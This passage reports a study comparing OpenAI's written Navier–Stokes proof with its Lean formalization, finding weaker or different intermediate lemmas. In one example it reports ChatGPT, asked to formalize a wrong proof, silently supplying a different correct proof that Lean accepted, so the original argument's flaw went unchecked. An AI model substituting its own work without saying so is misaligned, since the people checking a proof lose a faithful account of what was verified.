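Alpöge published no conventional proof, so there was no text to compare with his code. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and described the Lean version as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some intermediate results differ.

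One lemma bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F, where F is a function on a two-dimensional torus and N is differentiation in a fixed direction. To bound them up to order m, the paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from bounding F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If the derivatives of F up to order r are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most about |k|⁻ʳ. Undoing N can multiply this bound by |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by |k|ᵐ. The bound becomes |k|⁻³ when r = m + 4 and |k|⁻⁴ when r = m + 5. Both sums over k are finite in two dimensions, so both arguments work, but the Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F.

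When the team asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to look for mistranslations in this lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes. A language model can apparently check a translation well when someone tells it where to look. In a second case, a bound on pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument, and neither inequality follows easily from the other.

In a simpler example from the same study, the team gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the team asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof, based on the correct factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof of the same theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

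Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. To certify the paper as well as the theorem, someone would have to translate every lemma faithfully and check that the Lean proof follows the written one.
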